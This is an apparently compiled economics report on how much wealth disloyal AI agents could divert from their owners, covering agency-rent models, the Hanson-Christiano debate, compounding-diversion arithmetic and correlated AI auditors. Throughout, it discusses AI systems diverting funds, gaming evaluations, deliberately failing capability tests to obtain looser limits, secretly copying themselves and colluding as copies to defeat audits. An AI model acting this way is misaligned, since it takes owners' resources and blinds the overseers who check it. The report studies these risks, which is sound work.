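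Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, builds a model from the observer's point of view. Ordinary economics describes what people use as consumption and what machines use as investment. Korinek describes both in the same way. Each kind of entity absorbs resources to maintain, improve or multiply itself, and each supplies work. Output comes from human work, machine work and something in fixed supply, such as land or energy. It is then split between the two:

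Xh + Xm = Y

where Xh is what humans absorb and Xm is what machines absorb. Economists can use this model to ask how much machines end up with. In a model where people own all the capital, they have already answered that question.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which people consume 20 and the other 80 go into new robots and data centres. Trammell and Patel would say that the owners earned nearly all of it and chose to invest 80. Korinek would record 20 for humans and 80 for machines. The robots and data centres are the same in both accounts, so which account is right depends on whether the owners could have spent the 80 on themselves.

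While discussing the tastes of the rich, Patel said that Mark Zuckerberg could tell Meta to pay out its wealth as dividends and spend the money, but he prefers to let it grow. The growth is his investment as long as such an order would work. If AI systems ran Meta and would evade the order, the company's accounts could look the same until he gave it.

In Korinek's model, machines can gain control of resources with or without legal property rights. If the law lets them own property, they may start with some wealth and then accumulate it faster than people by being more productive or more patient. Otherwise, they may use force or extract rents through superior intelligence. He gives the example of a computer virus, which uses people's computers without needing to be conscious or own anything.

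A shortage of land or energy limits people as well as AI systems, and Korinek regards this shortage as what endangers humanity. If machines can use the same land and energy more productively, people may be unable to afford enough of either to live on. To prevent this, he proposes a guaranteed subsistence income, restricted property rights reserved for humans, and policies that steer technological progress.

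Korinek shows that an economy run by machines for machines is possible, but not that it is likely. A model in which machines pursue their own ends can't be evidence that real AI systems do, and the same limit applies to a model in which owners receive all the income. He lists developments that fit his account, including expensive programmers, expensive land in Silicon Valley and a falling labour share, but these would also occur if loyal machines made their owners rich. The labour share may not have fallen, since Imas cited research that finds no decline when accounting methods are kept constant.

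According to Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Korinek also expected either "AI-enhanced elites or autonomous machines" to dominate the labour market once AI surpasses human general intelligence. The AI systems would serve some people at the expense of others in the first case and themselves in the second.

Other economists have begun to study what happens when AI systems' aims differ from people's. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), a survey chapter for an economics handbook, treats what institutions such agents would need as an open question. It covers a model by Ely and Szentes in which AI can make either goods for humans or more copies of itself, and which includes "mutant machines" with tendencies of their own. The critics are therefore wrong if they mean that economics cannot represent disloyal AI, but economists who represent it still need to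 know how much a disloyal system could take. Korinek lists rent extraction, which is what the disloyal fund manager did, but does not estimate its size.

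## How self-interested AI agents might be kept in check by pay and monitoring

Principal-agent theory can help work out how much a disloyal AI system could take. A principal who expects cheating can pay for good results and check the work. If that keeps their takings small, AI systems might stay poor even if none of them is loyal. Hanson relied on this theory in a dispute that began in 2019.

### Christiano's scenario and Hanson's reply

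The dispute started with a forecast by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, which Hanson quotes at length in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. Christiano expected trouble from the difference between goals people can measure and goals they can't, and doubted that an AI catastrophe would begin with one malicious system surprising its makers. For example, a campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can test hundreds of messages and keep whichever works, but trial and error won't help Bob decide whether Alice would build the kind of society he wants, because no quick test shows whether he decided well.

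Machine learning makes measurable goals much easier to reach, and Christiano feared that these goals would gradually crowd out what people actually want. Companies would raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Advisers would convince investors that they had done some good instead of helping them do it.

Some AI systems might also come to seek influence, as corrupt officials and growth-obsessed companies do. Such a system would game any standard people used to judge it, so it would look obedient for as long as that helped it gain influence. Eventually an automated company might abscond with its owners' money, and many systems might fail together in a way people could not reverse.

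Hanson read Christiano as making a claim about agency, namely that as AI systems become more capable, their rents and the harm to their principals grow so much that people end up far worse off. He knew of nothing in the academic literature that supported this. He argued that if intelligence alone made agents ruinous, this should have shown up in economists' models, where agents typically reason perfectly. Yet the rents in those models are modest.

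Hanson also thought it plausible that rents grow only in proportion to the value of the work. A system that produces $100 and keeps $5 might later produce $1,000 and keep $50, which would leave its owner much better off. Google Scholar listed 234,000 papers with the keyword "principal-agent", and he thought anyone who believes AI is radically different from the cases in that literature should have to argue for it.

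Hanson's reply does not answer the older concern that paid AI systems could save and eventually hold most capital. He sets it aside because it was not what Christiano feared. But it matters a great deal to whether AI systems will stay poor, since a system that openly earns a wage and saves it could build wealth without any agency rent.

Hanson lists conditions that make agents harder to manage, and only some of them may apply to AI. He says agents cause more trouble when they are unique, impatient or averse to risk. An owner can replace an AI system with a near-identical copy, and some systems may be very patient. But agents also cause more trouble when they can hide what they know and do, and when they can easily coordinate. Rauba and colleagues note that a supervisor may not see what an AI agent has read, and that the agent typically composes its explanation of a decision after making it.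 Copies of one system might also coordinate more easily than human strangers.

Economists had already described part of Christiano's worry. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point to research on agents who have several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. A strong bonus for the measurable tasks draws effort away from the others, so the principal may do better with a weaker bonus. For example, a school that pays teachers by test scores may get higher scores and worse teaching. This research supports Christiano's claim that measurable targets distort behaviour, though it doesn't show that the damage becomes catastrophic.

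### What honest work costs

A numerical example shows where agency rents come from. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes the standard model, in which the principal sees the result of the agent's work but not the work itself, and therefore pays for results. Payments can't be negative, so the agent can't be fined. Economists call this restriction limited liability.

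Suppose a firm asks an AI system to find a cheaper supplier. The system should spend an hour of computing time on a careful search, but it could spend the hour on its own project and pick a supplier almost at random. The hour is worth 10 dollars to it. A careful search succeeds with probability 0.8, and a careless one with probability 0.4. The firm can't see how the system used the hour, so it offers a bonus of B dollars for success. The firm could pay the bonus in computing time that the system may use as it likes, which Carlier and Davidson suggest as a substitute for wages.

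The system will search carefully if

0.8B − 10 ≥ 0.4B

so the smallest bonus that works is 10/(0.8 − 0.4), or 25 dollars. The system then receives 0.8 × 25 = 20 dollars on average. Ten dollars would have made up for the lost hour, and the other 10 are an agency rent. The firm has to leave the system this much because a careless search would still win the bonus four times in ten, which is worth 10 dollars on average.

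The rent depends heavily on how often careless work succeeds.

| Chance of success without effort | Smallest bonus that works | Average pay | Agency rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 80 | 70 |

In general, if effort costs c and success has probability e with effort and s without it, the rent is

sc/(e − s)

The rent becomes very large as s approaches e, because the result is then almost no evidence of whether the agent worked. If the firm could watch the system search, it could pay 10 dollars for a careful search and nothing for a careless one, and there would be no rent.

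The rent is also limited because the firm can refuse to pay a bonus and accept careless work. Let V be the value of a success to the firm. The bonus is worth paying only if the value of the extra output, (e − s)V, covers the average pay, ec/(e − s), so the rent can never exceed a quarter of eV, the average output of careful work. With the 25-dollar bonus, a success has to be worth at least 50 dollars before the firm will pay. At that value, careful work produces 40 dollars on average, and the rent of 10 dollars is a quarter of that. If a success is worth 500 dollars, the same rent is only 2.5 per cent of output. This supports Hanson's view that perfectly rational, selfish agents may get fairly little.

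The ceiling doesn't limit what the system takes when the firm decides not to pay a bonus. Suppose careless work succeeds with probability 0.7 and a success is worth 500 dollars. A careful search would add an average of 50 dollars of output but cost an average of 80 dollars in pay. The firm earns more by offering no bonus, so the system spends every hour on its own project.

Pay is also an awkward tool for controlling an agent whose aims the owner would oppose. A system that works honestly for the 25-dollar bonus gets, on average, 20 dollars' worth of computing time for its own projects, whereas without a bonus it would have had only the stolen hour, worth 10 dollars. The bonus gets the firm better suppliers, but it doubles the resources a disloyal system has for its own ends. Employers rarely need to worry about what their human staff buy with their wages, so economists have had little reason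 to count the whole wage as a danger.

Hanson's proportional growth holds in this model if every sum of money doubles and the probabilities stay the same. But greater ability could change the probabilities. If a more capable system's careless work succeeded seven times in ten, the rent would rise from 10 dollars to 70, even though its careful work produced no more than before. If instead its careful work succeeded every time and its careless work still succeeded four times in ten, the rent would fall to 6.7 dollars. The assumption that agents reason perfectly doesn't determine which of these would happen.

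### When competition removes the rent

The computer engineer Wei Dai, commenting on Carlier and Davidson's essay, asked why poor monitoring should give agents any rent. If many agents want the job, he reasoned, they should bid down the pay until no rent remains. He cited a textbook model in which the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and the agent gets no rent, even though their interests differ and the principal can't monitor perfectly. He suggested that a rent that exists only because agents face little competition is a monopoly rent.

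Whether bidding can remove the rent in the supplier example depends on limited liability. A rival copy might offer to do the search for a bonus of 20 dollars instead of 25. Careful work would then earn it 6 dollars on average after the cost of the hour, while careless work would earn it 8. The firm can work out that the copy would do better by being careless, so it should turn down the cheaper offer. Competition over the bonus therefore leaves the rent in place when agents have nothing to lose.

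If the agents can pay a fine, Wei Dai is right. The firm could pay 15 dollars for success and charge 10 for failure. On average, careful work would then earn 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 10 = 10 dollars, which just covers the cost of the hour, and careless work would earn nothing. Competition between copies would push them towards this contract and eliminate the rent. But an AI system that can't own property can't pay the fine. The legal rule that is supposed to keep AI systems poor may therefore help preserve their agency rents.

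An owner could threaten to take away a system's access instead of its money. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments (2026)* treats an agent's future permissions as an incentive. A system that wants to keep its access to tools, computing power or financial transactions has a reason to behave well if it could lose that access by behaving badly. The threat is weaker if the system expects to lose its access anyway, perhaps because its owner plans to replace it.

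Such threats are also limited, because an owner can't take away more than the system has. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints (2025)* gives the example of an AI assistant that expects a dissatisfied user to stop using it. The user could lose far more from a very bad answer than the rest of their dealings with the assistant are worth, but the assistant can lose only those dealings, so penalising the worst outcomes more heavily has no effect.

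Carlier and Davidson conceded part of Wei Dai's point. They had written that the literature confirms that AI agents will get some rents, but they revised this to say that AI agents could get some. They still thought rents likely, because eliminating them would require near-perfect competition, which hardly ever exists. Competition among copies of an AI agent could be unusually strong, but if the copies share the same aims, they might decline to undercut each other.

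### What the literature leaves out

In 2020 Carlier and Davidson examined whether the principal-agent literature counts against Christiano's scenario. Christiano told them that the scenario requires only ordinary agency rents, because most of the loss comes later, when AI systems have used their rents to gain more influence over the future than people have. People could be richer than ever by then and still have lost control. So Hanson could be right that rents are modest, and the scenario could still happen if small rents can add up over the years.

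Hanson and Christiano agree that AI systems' own wealth would come from agency rents. Hanson compared AI systems to slaves, whose owners took most of what they earned above subsistence. Similarly, most of the wealth that AI systems produce could go to their owners, leaving the systems only their running costs and any agency rents. Christiano said that computers would become rich through agency rents, not just by becoming cleverer than people. How rich AI systems could become therefore depends mainly on the size of these rents, at least while the law stops them from keeping open wages.

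Carlier and Davidson found little research on that size. They searched extensively and consulted several contract theorists, but found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Economists usually limit both sides' reasoning equally or make the principal more capable, because they often study firms that exploit their customers' mistakes. When someone hires a much more capable AI system, the principal is the less capable side.

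They also found that small changes in assumptions can greatly change the results. In the supplier example, raising the chance that careless work succeeds from 0.7 to 0.75 raises the rent from $70 to $150. Dütting and colleagues report that small errors in the principal's estimates can also change which contract is best, and that the best contract sometimes pays the agent less for a better result. Findings about salespeople or chief executives may therefore be a poor guide to AI systems.

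Most of the models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. Carlier and Davidson pointed out that this leaves out the accidents that worry many AI researchers, in which a system does something catastrophic that nobody had thought of. A few economists have modelled principals who are unaware of some actions. In one model, an employer doesn't realise that a worker can improve short-run results in ways that make later ones worse. The employer ends up worse off, but this follows almost directly from the assumption that the employer didn't know.

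The economist Gabriel Carroll obtained a more reassuring result in 2015, which Dütting and colleagues describe. If a principal knows only some of the agent's possible actions, the contract with the best guaranteed outcome for the principal pays the agent a fixed share of the proceeds. Suppose a success is worth 100 dollars and the firm offers its system half. A careful search would earn the system 40 dollars on average, or 30 after subtracting 10 for the lost hour. The system will choose an action the firm has never thought of only if that action also earns it at least 30 dollars. Because the system gets half the proceeds, the action must then produce at least 60 dollars on average, of which the firm keeps at least 30.

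This guarantee relies on two assumptions. The first is that no outcome is worth less than zero to the principal, so the worst an agent can do is produce nothing. The second is that the agent benefits from its actions only through its pay. If an AI system instead valued a secret copy of itself on an outside computer at 50 dollars, it would make the copy rather than do a careful search worth 30 dollars to it, even if the firm then earned nothing.

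The theory also leaves out what agents do with their rents. Carlier and Davidson give the example of an agent who uses her earnings to buy a gun and later shoots the principal. The shooting harms the principal, but it isn't part of the agency rent. Most of the models assume that somebody will enforce the contract.

Hanson objected to this assessment in the comments. He said his claim was about who has the burden of argument, and denied having said that the literature was strong evidence against high rents. He added that thousands of critics have complained that the results of economic models depend on unproven assumptions, and that the same complaint would count against theory in any field.

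On unknown actions, Hanson replied that real principals are often unaware of what their agents can do. If models that ignore this failed to explain many real agency problems, economists would have plenty of room to build better ones. He concluded that critics must claim either that unawareness about AI is very different in kind or scale, or that models of unawareness would be a real contribution to the literature. If they claim the second, he thought they had a mild duty to provide such models. He didn't mind if the results followed directly from the assumptions, since the same is true of supply and demand.

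Carlier and Davidson granted that an AI accident on the scale some researchers fear would be far outside ordinary experience, which they saw as a reason to doubt it. But they thought such an accident would follow fairly naturally if AI systems suddenly became vastly more intelligent than people.

Hanson's point about the burden of argument is fair against anyone who predicts enormous rents. It is less useful for showing that AI systems will stay poor, because that is also a prediction and needs evidence about agents much more capable than their principals. Carlier and Davidson counted two papers on such agents in the literature.

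### The child king

Hanson tried to address the gap in ability with the example of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He thought it far from obvious that cleverer agents would make the child worse off, and suspected the opposite.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, responded with examples of real monarchs in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*. Richard III was the official protector of the young Edward V of England, but deposed him and probably had him killed. The Empress Dowager Cixi, as regent of China, put the Guangxu Emperor under house arrest. Athitayawong became king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, at the age of ten, and his chief administrator removed him after 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists study agents in places where strong institutions punish flagrant betrayal. In politics, where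 institutions have often been weaker, agents have taken everything. He concluded that Hanson's argument depends entirely on there being institutions or rivals that can stop AI systems from abusing their position.

A commenter replied that Armstrong had selected examples of failure. Judging whether a gap in wisdom is dangerous would require knowing whether advisers overthrow child rulers more often than adult ones. If they overthrew 10% of each, the child's inexperience would seem to make no difference, but if they overthrew 30% of children and 10% of adults, it would look very dangerous. Nobody in the exchange gave the actual rates. Armstrong answered that he had mentioned children mainly because Hanson did, and that his point was that economists seldom if ever list overthrow among agency problems. The commenter agreed that overthrow fits poorly into that literature.

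The rates would be weaker evidence than they seem. A child king's regent is probably about as clever as an adult king's minister, so the two cases differ mainly in the ability of the principal. The worry about AI is that agents will become far more able than any minister has been. The commenter acknowledged this limitation.

Another participant in the discussion thought Hanson had answered the wrong question. Hanson had asked whether AI agents would be dangerous on average, while Christiano feared that at least one powerful system would be. If each of 1,000 AI systems independently had a one in a thousand chance of turning on its owner, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 63 per cent. One betrayal would not necessarily make AI systems rich as a group, but it could if the system controlled enough or if many copies acted together.

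### Models of misaligned AI agents

Hanson appealed to perfectly rational agents, but another commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that a model can't show what happens as agents get smarter if they are all already as rational as possible. Economists have only recently begun to study misaligned AI, as Fudenberg and Liang (2025) observe in *Friend or Foe*, but some of the new models let agents' ability vary.

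Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study an owner who doesn't know what an AI system wants or what it can do. The owner tests the system and then decides how much to let it do, for example by setting a spending limit. A system can fail a test on purpose, but it can't pass one that is beyond its abilities. The system's bias is the distance between the action it prefers and the one its owner wants.

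In this model, whether testing helps depends on how bias changes with ability. If more capable systems are less biased, the owner can give them looser limits, and no system gains by hiding its ability. The owner then does as well as if the system's ability and bias were known from the start. If more capable systems are more biased, the owner would like to give them tighter limits. But if a mediocre system could spend $90,000 a day and a more capable one only $70,000, the more capable system could do badly on the test to get the higher limit. Testing then doesn't help, and the owner can do no better than set one limit for every system. Hanson's child king may likewise gain or lose from cleverer advisers, depending on how their aims differ from those of less clever ones.

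Bergemann and colleagues also consider overseers who are weaker than the systems they oversee, a case that Carlier and Davidson found almost entirely missing. A weak monitor can't identify the right action and may be biased itself. But it can see the stronger system's bias, perhaps by reading its reasoning, and it chooses the system's reward from a menu designed by people. With the right menu, the strong system does exactly what people want, whatever the monitor's bias. In another example, several agents compete because their rewards depend on one another's actions. People then get very nearly the outcome they want, provided the agents' possible biases follow a pattern known to people in advance.

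Some of these results assume that rewards are free and unlimited. This can make sense in training, where a reward is a number that costs nothing to increase. A system that wanted only a high number would also take no wealth from anyone. But a system that wants computing power for its own projects needs real resources, which its owner can't offer in unlimited amounts.

Owners can also limit their losses by restricting what they delegate. Fudenberg and Liang consider a doctor who doesn't know whether a medical AI system is friendly or hostile. The doctor knows that 40 per cent of patients need a treatment, so a hostile system can't claim that everyone does. But it can still mislead the doctor about which patients need it. Suppose a test splits the patients into two groups. Everyone in the smaller group, which has 40 per cent of the patients, needs treatment, and nobody in the larger group does.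 The system reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and two-thirds of the larger group do. The total still comes to 40 per cent, but the doctor treats only patients who don't need it.

The doctor can protect patients by limiting how many of them the system can affect. If 25 per cent of patients need treatment and the system can single out only 1 per cent of them, it can cause wrong treatment for at most that 1 per cent. But a friendly system can't help many patients either. In the same way, a firm that gives an AI manager 1 million dollars of its 100 million limits both its losses and its gains. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment (2025)* similarly concludes that it can be rational to delegate particular tasks to a misaligned agent, but that delegating everything requires near-perfect alignment. Such limits work even if the AI is disloyal, but they protect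 owners less as owners hand over more of their affairs.

The economist Gabor Pinter has built a model that bears more directly on how much disloyal AI systems would take. In Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, each firm gives an AI agent some computing capacity, and the agent divides it between useful work and an unauthorised task. The agent cares about the firm's profit, but also about a score from the unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the underlying problem. It chooses how much capacity to divert so as to maximise

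mΠ(A − b) + f(b)

where A is the firm's computing capacity, b is the amount diverted, Π is the profit from the capacity left for useful work, m is the share of profit that people expect to keep after any disaster, and f is the score.

Prices restrain diversion in this model. When agents throughout the economy divert more capacity, firms have less useful AI work to combine with human labour, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining AI work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to stop diverting. An agent that cares only a little about its score may divert nothing, even though its aims differ from its owner's.

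But diversion also raises the chance of a disaster that destroys output across the whole economy. Such a disaster would cut the firm's profit but not the agent's score, so each agent gains less from useful work the more the other agents divert. The same economy can therefore settle at very different levels of diversion. With the numbers Pinter chose for his illustration, the agents divert about 3 per cent of computing capacity in one equilibrium and 87 per cent in another. There is a third equilibrium at 35 per cent, but small errors in what the agents expect would move the economy away from it. The chance of a disaster that destroys 99 per cent of output is about 14 per cent in the low-diversion equilibrium and almost 99 per cent in the high-diversion one. Before any disaster, output is only about a third lower in the high-diversion equilibrium.

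Monitoring has mixed effects in the model. If every firm spends more on checking its AI agent, the agents do more useful work, firms compete for workers and wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, which partly cancels the benefit of the checks. Firms can do better collectively by moving some money from computing capacity to monitoring. Putting many firms' agents under one AI controller could raise or lower diversion, because the controller would consider both that diversion lowers its firms' wage bills and that it makes a disaster more likely.

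Pinter asked several frontier AI models for plausible values for his equations. Their central estimates imply that, for now, there is a single equilibrium with relatively low diversion. He describes the exercise as exploratory, and it is weak evidence because the AI models were estimating how much systems like themselves would misbehave.

Price discipline works here only because the agent wants the firm to make money. Pinter suggests one selfish reason, that the firm's revenue may pay for the agent's computing power. An agent with no interest in profit would divert everything. An agent with another source of computing power would care less about the firm's success. The disloyal fund manager was building such a source when it steered the firm's money to a computing company that asked few questions.

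Pinter also extends the model to many periods, in which households save and build up AI capacity. The agents' reward is still a score, which they can't invest, so in the model they can't grow rich from what they diverted earlier.

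## How small diversions could add up

Unlike the agents in Pinter's model, an AI system that diverts money can invest it. That money earns a return, and each year's diversion adds to the total. AI systems could therefore end up with most wealth even if they passed on nearly everything they earned, as long as the small remainder kept growing and nobody took it back.

### A slow leak and a fast one

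This simple model is an illustration made for this report, not a published result. People own all the wealth at the start. All wealth earns the same return, r. AI agents divert a share, d, of the income on human-owned wealth and reinvest it. Nobody spends anything. Suppose people have 100 dollars, r is 5 per cent a year and d is 2 per cent. The money earns 5 dollars in a year, and the agents divert 10 cents of that.

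Diversion is the only thing that changes the shares, because all wealth grows at the same rate. If income arrives continuously, the human share of wealth after t years is

exp(−r d t)

At these rates the human share takes about 690 years to halve. If r is 30 per cent and d is 5 per cent, it takes about 46 years. No large economy has sustained growth near 30 per cent a year, but some forecasts of full automation involve growth that fast.

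Whatever the return, the human share halves by the time total wealth has doubled 1/d times. This takes 50 doublings if d is 2 per cent and 20 if it is 5 per cent. Wealth doubles about every 14 years at a return of 5 per cent and every 2.3 years at 30 per cent, so people have much less time to find and stop a given diversion when returns are high.

As in Christiano's scenario, people would not feel poor while this happened. In the 46-year case, total wealth doubles 20 times, so the half that people still held would be worth more than 500,000 times what they started with.

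### Recovery as a substitute for loyalty

Owners may get some of the money back. Let q be the recovery rate, the share of diverted wealth that owners, auditors or courts take back each year. If h is the human share, diversion removes r d h a year and recovery returns q(1 − h). The two are equal when

h = q/(q + r d)

and the human share settles at that level.

| Return and diversion rate | No recovery | q = 1% | q = 10% |
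|---|---|---|---|
| r = 5%, d = 2% | Falls towards zero | 91% | 99% |
| r = 30%, d = 5% | Falls towards zero | 40% | 87% |

The economic boundedness argument therefore doesn't require perfectly loyal AI. If people want to keep at least 90 per cent of wealth permanently and the recovery rate is 10 per cent, they could tolerate a diversion rate of 22 per cent in the slow economy but only 3.7 per cent in the fast one. With a recovery rate of 1 per cent, the limits would be 2.2 and 0.37 per cent. The tolerable diversion rate is proportional to the recovery rate and inversely proportional to the return, which is six times as high in the fast economy.

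Recovery in this model is demanding, though, because every year owners have to take back the same share of everything that agents have diverted and still hold, including the profits on it. If owners instead recovered 30 per cent of each diversion immediately and never found the rest, the effect would be the same as cutting d from 5 to 3.5 per cent. In the fast economy, the human share would then halve in 66 years instead of 46, but it would still fall towards zero.

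A court that orders an agent to return only the original sum would also leave the agent with the gains. At a return of 30 per cent, compounded continuously, money grows about twentyfold in ten years, so the court would recover only about 5 per cent of the total.

### Spending and unequal returns

Human spending speeds up the loss. If people spend 2 per cent of their wealth each year and AI systems reinvest everything, the human share halves in about 150 years instead of 690 in the slow economy, and in about 34 years instead of 46 in the fast one. The difference is bigger in the slow economy because spending there uses up two-fifths of the return. If AI systems spent their takings on their goals instead of saving them, the human share would fall more slowly.

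The result also depends heavily on the return the diverted wealth earns. If it earned 6 per cent in the slow economy while human wealth earned 5, the human share would halve in about 225 years. If it earned 4 per cent, the human share would never fall below 90 per cent, even without any recovery. AI systems might be excellent investors, but one trying to avoid attention may have to choose investments that get little scrutiny, and these may earn low returns.

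The diversion rate could also change as the economy grows. In the low-diversion equilibrium of Pinter's numerical illustration, agents divert about 3 per cent of computing capacity. His formulas imply that they would divert about 10 per cent of a small addition to that capacity, or about 23 per cent once they account for the greater risk of a disaster. A constant d may therefore be too optimistic for an economy that keeps adding computing power. After a disaster in his model, households save less, AI capacity shrinks, and agents divert a smaller share of it until saving has rebuilt it.

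### Whether the diverted wealth lasts and works together

The model assumes that diverted wealth serves the AI systems' ends for ever. But firms replace their AI systems often, and a system can't direct anything after its owner switches it off. If systems last two years on average and their arrangements end with them, this would work like a recovery rate of 50 per cent a year, and people in the fast economy would keep about 97 per cent of wealth. The firms that lost the money might never get it back, but some person would control it again.

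Some arrangements would last longer. The research contractor the disloyal fund manager hired would already have done the work, and the computing company could still be running programs the firm knew nothing about. A replacement system with the same goals could also renew the contracts.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) expects successful companies run by AI systems to accumulate resources. It points out that a human owner will not naturally want the company's assets to serve an AI system's goal that the owner doesn't share. That is a good reason to expect owners to act when they notice such a goal, but they are less likely to notice it if the system's choices look like ordinary business costs.

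It also matters whether the systems have the same goals. If a thousand systems with unrelated goals split half of all wealth equally, each would control 0.05 per cent and might spend much of it working against the others. If the thousand systems were copies with a single goal, they would use their half as a single fund. Because people have differing goals too, a united group of AI systems could become more powerful than any human government or company long before it held half of all wealth.

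### Lawful diversion and theft

People who control companies can benefit at other investors' expense in many ways. *Optimal Ownership* (Hu, Yang and Zhu, 2025) lists excessive pay, perks, deals with related companies, and "tunneling", which means moving a company's resources to whoever controls it. Some of these can be criminal, but a generous salary that the board approved usually isn't.

An AI system might favour certain suppliers, as the disloyal fund manager did, or ask for twice the computing budget it needs and use the rest for its own projects. If the owner approved the budget and the suppliers did the work, the owner would probably have no legal claim to the money. If the system instead wired the same amount to a hidden account, that would be theft, and the owner could demand the money back.

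The outcome can depend on whether agents divert wealth lawfully or steal it. Suppose agents in the fast economy lawfully divert 4 per cent of income and steal another 1 per cent. Each year, owners take back half of the stolen wealth but only 1 per cent of the lawfully diverted wealth. People would end up with about 45 per cent of all wealth, while lawful diversion would account for about 54 per cent and theft for only 0.3 per cent. Even if owners recovered every stolen dollar at once, the human share would barely rise. An economist who relies on owners recovering diverted wealth therefore has to explain how they would get back money they agreed to spend.

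### What people take from their employers

Nobody knows what diversion rate to expect from disloyal AI systems, but there are some estimates for people. In *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, fraud examiners estimate that organisations lose 5 per cent of their revenue to fraud each year. The association applies this figure to world output to get a global loss of more than 5.5 trillion dollars a year, so both numbers rest on the examiners' opinion.

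Diverting a given share of revenue also takes a larger share of capital income. Suppose a firm has revenue of 100 million dollars and would make a profit of 15 million if nobody stole from it. Fraud that took 5 per cent of revenue would cost the owners 5 million, a third of their income. At that rate of diversion, the human share would halve in about seven years in the fast economy. Human economies can withstand fraud because the thieves are people too, so the stolen wealth stays with people.

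ACFE's other figures come from 2,402 completed investigations, so they leave out frauds that nobody detected. Each was an examiner's largest case between January 2024 and September 2025, so the sample probably has too few small frauds. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before detection. Of the victim organisations, 56 per cent recovered nothing, 29 per cent recovered part of their losses and 15 per cent recovered everything. If partial recoveries returned half the money on average, the average victim got back about 30 per cent. That resembles the one-time recovery in the earlier example, which only delayed the fall in the human share. The survey doesn't give an annual recovery rate, and the share recovered across all fraud is probably lower than 30 per cent, because victims recover nothing from frauds they never detect.

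The survey also found larger losses when more people took part and when the perpetrator had more authority. The median loss was $55,000 when one person committed the fraud and $324,000 when three or more did. It was $50,000 for ordinary employees and $475,000 for owners and executives. Large frauds may need more people, so the first comparison doesn't prove that working together makes thieves more successful. But both comparisons give some reason to worry about AI systems that share goals and run large parts of a business.

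Research on what company managers take for themselves, including by lawful means, gives a much lower estimate. *Measuring Agency Costs over the Business Cycle* (Westermann, 2018) puts managers' private benefits at 0.43 per cent of their firms' net income on average. Net income is what remains for shareholders after costs, interest and tax, so this figure is close to what d measures.

Westermann inferred these benefits from a model in which a manager captures part of the firm's income and prefers to borrow less than shareholders would like, because interest payments leave less to capture. She fitted the model to data on real firms' finances and executive pay to estimate how much their managers were taking. The estimates ranged from zero to more than 10 per cent of net income, and averaged 0.81 per cent among firms above the median. If real firms borrow little for some other reason, these estimates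 could be too high.

Shareholders who control a company seem to take more than hired managers do. *Agency Conflicts Around the World* (Morellec, Nikolov and Schürhoff, 2017) applies a similar method to 12,652 firms in 14 countries. It estimates that controlling shareholders take 4.4 per cent of free cash flow (roughly the cash left after a firm pays its costs and invests) on average, and 2.6 per cent at the median firm. These private benefits fell after France and Italy gave minority shareholders more say, which suggests that rules can lower the diversion rate as well as raise the recovery rate.

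The next table shows how long the human share would take to halve, without recovery, if AI systems diverted income at these rates. It treats free cash flow as capital income, which is only roughly right.

| Diversion rate | r = 5% | r = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43%, the average in Westermann | 3,200 years | 540 years |
| 4.4%, the average in Morellec and colleagues | 315 years | 53 years |
| 10%, near the top of Westermann's range | 140 years | 23 years |

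On the lowest estimate, AI systems that behaved like hired managers would not threaten human wealth for centuries, even in an economy growing at 30 per cent. But the managers in these studies worked under human boards and courts, wanted to avoid prison, and had skills similar to their supervisors'. Their behaviour reflects that supervision as well as their own honesty, so a disloyal AI system under weaker supervision might take far more. It might also take less, if owners can inspect its work more closely than a person's.

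Human managers also vary a lot, which protects owners as a group. Suppose half of all wealth in the fast economy had honest managers and the other half had managers who diverted 10 per cent of the income. The average diversion rate would be 5 per cent, but people would still hold about 62 per cent of wealth after 46 years and would never hold less than half. If every manager were a copy of one AI system that diverted 5 per cent, people would hold only half by then, and their share would keep falling. The diversion would also be harder to notice, because no honest manager would be earning a better return for comparison.

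## Whether courts, auditors and customers could restrain disloyal AI

Owners can make up their losses from disloyal AI managers by recovering what was taken, but only if someone reliably finds it. In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Armstrong wrote that we can't count on institutions to detect and punish abuses by powerful AI agents, though he left his reasons for another time.

People still do most enforcement work, but much of it is reading invoices, comparing prices and drafting claims, and companies are building AI systems to do these tasks. The firm with the 100 million dollar fund might use one AI system to manage the money, another to audit the manager and a third to check the auditor. If the firm doubts the manager's loyalty, it has the same reason to doubt the loyalty of the other two. Adding more AI checkers won't resolve the doubt unless the firm has a reason to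 trust one of them that doesn't depend on another AI system.

Human firms also face the problem that every monitor needs a monitor, yet they still function. A dishonest bookkeeper would have to win over an outside auditor, a bank and perhaps a judge, who all have different employers and ambitions. The danger with AI is that copies of one system might do all these jobs.

### Three auditors

If three AI auditors each miss 10 per cent of thefts from the fund, and their failures are independent, all three will miss the same theft only once in a thousand thefts (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they are identical copies reading the same records, they will all miss the same 10 per cent, and the firm gains nothing by paying for the second and third audits.

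The failures of most real auditors would be partly correlated. A correlation of 0 means that the auditors fail independently, and 1 means that they always fail together. One simple way to model a correlation of 0.4 is to treat the auditors as a single auditor for 40 per cent of thefts and as independent for the rest.

| The three auditors | Chance that all three miss a theft |
|---|---|
| Honest and independent | 0.1% |
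| Honest, with a correlation of 0.4 | 4% |
| Honest and identical | 10% |
| Sharing the disloyal manager's goals | Up to 100% |

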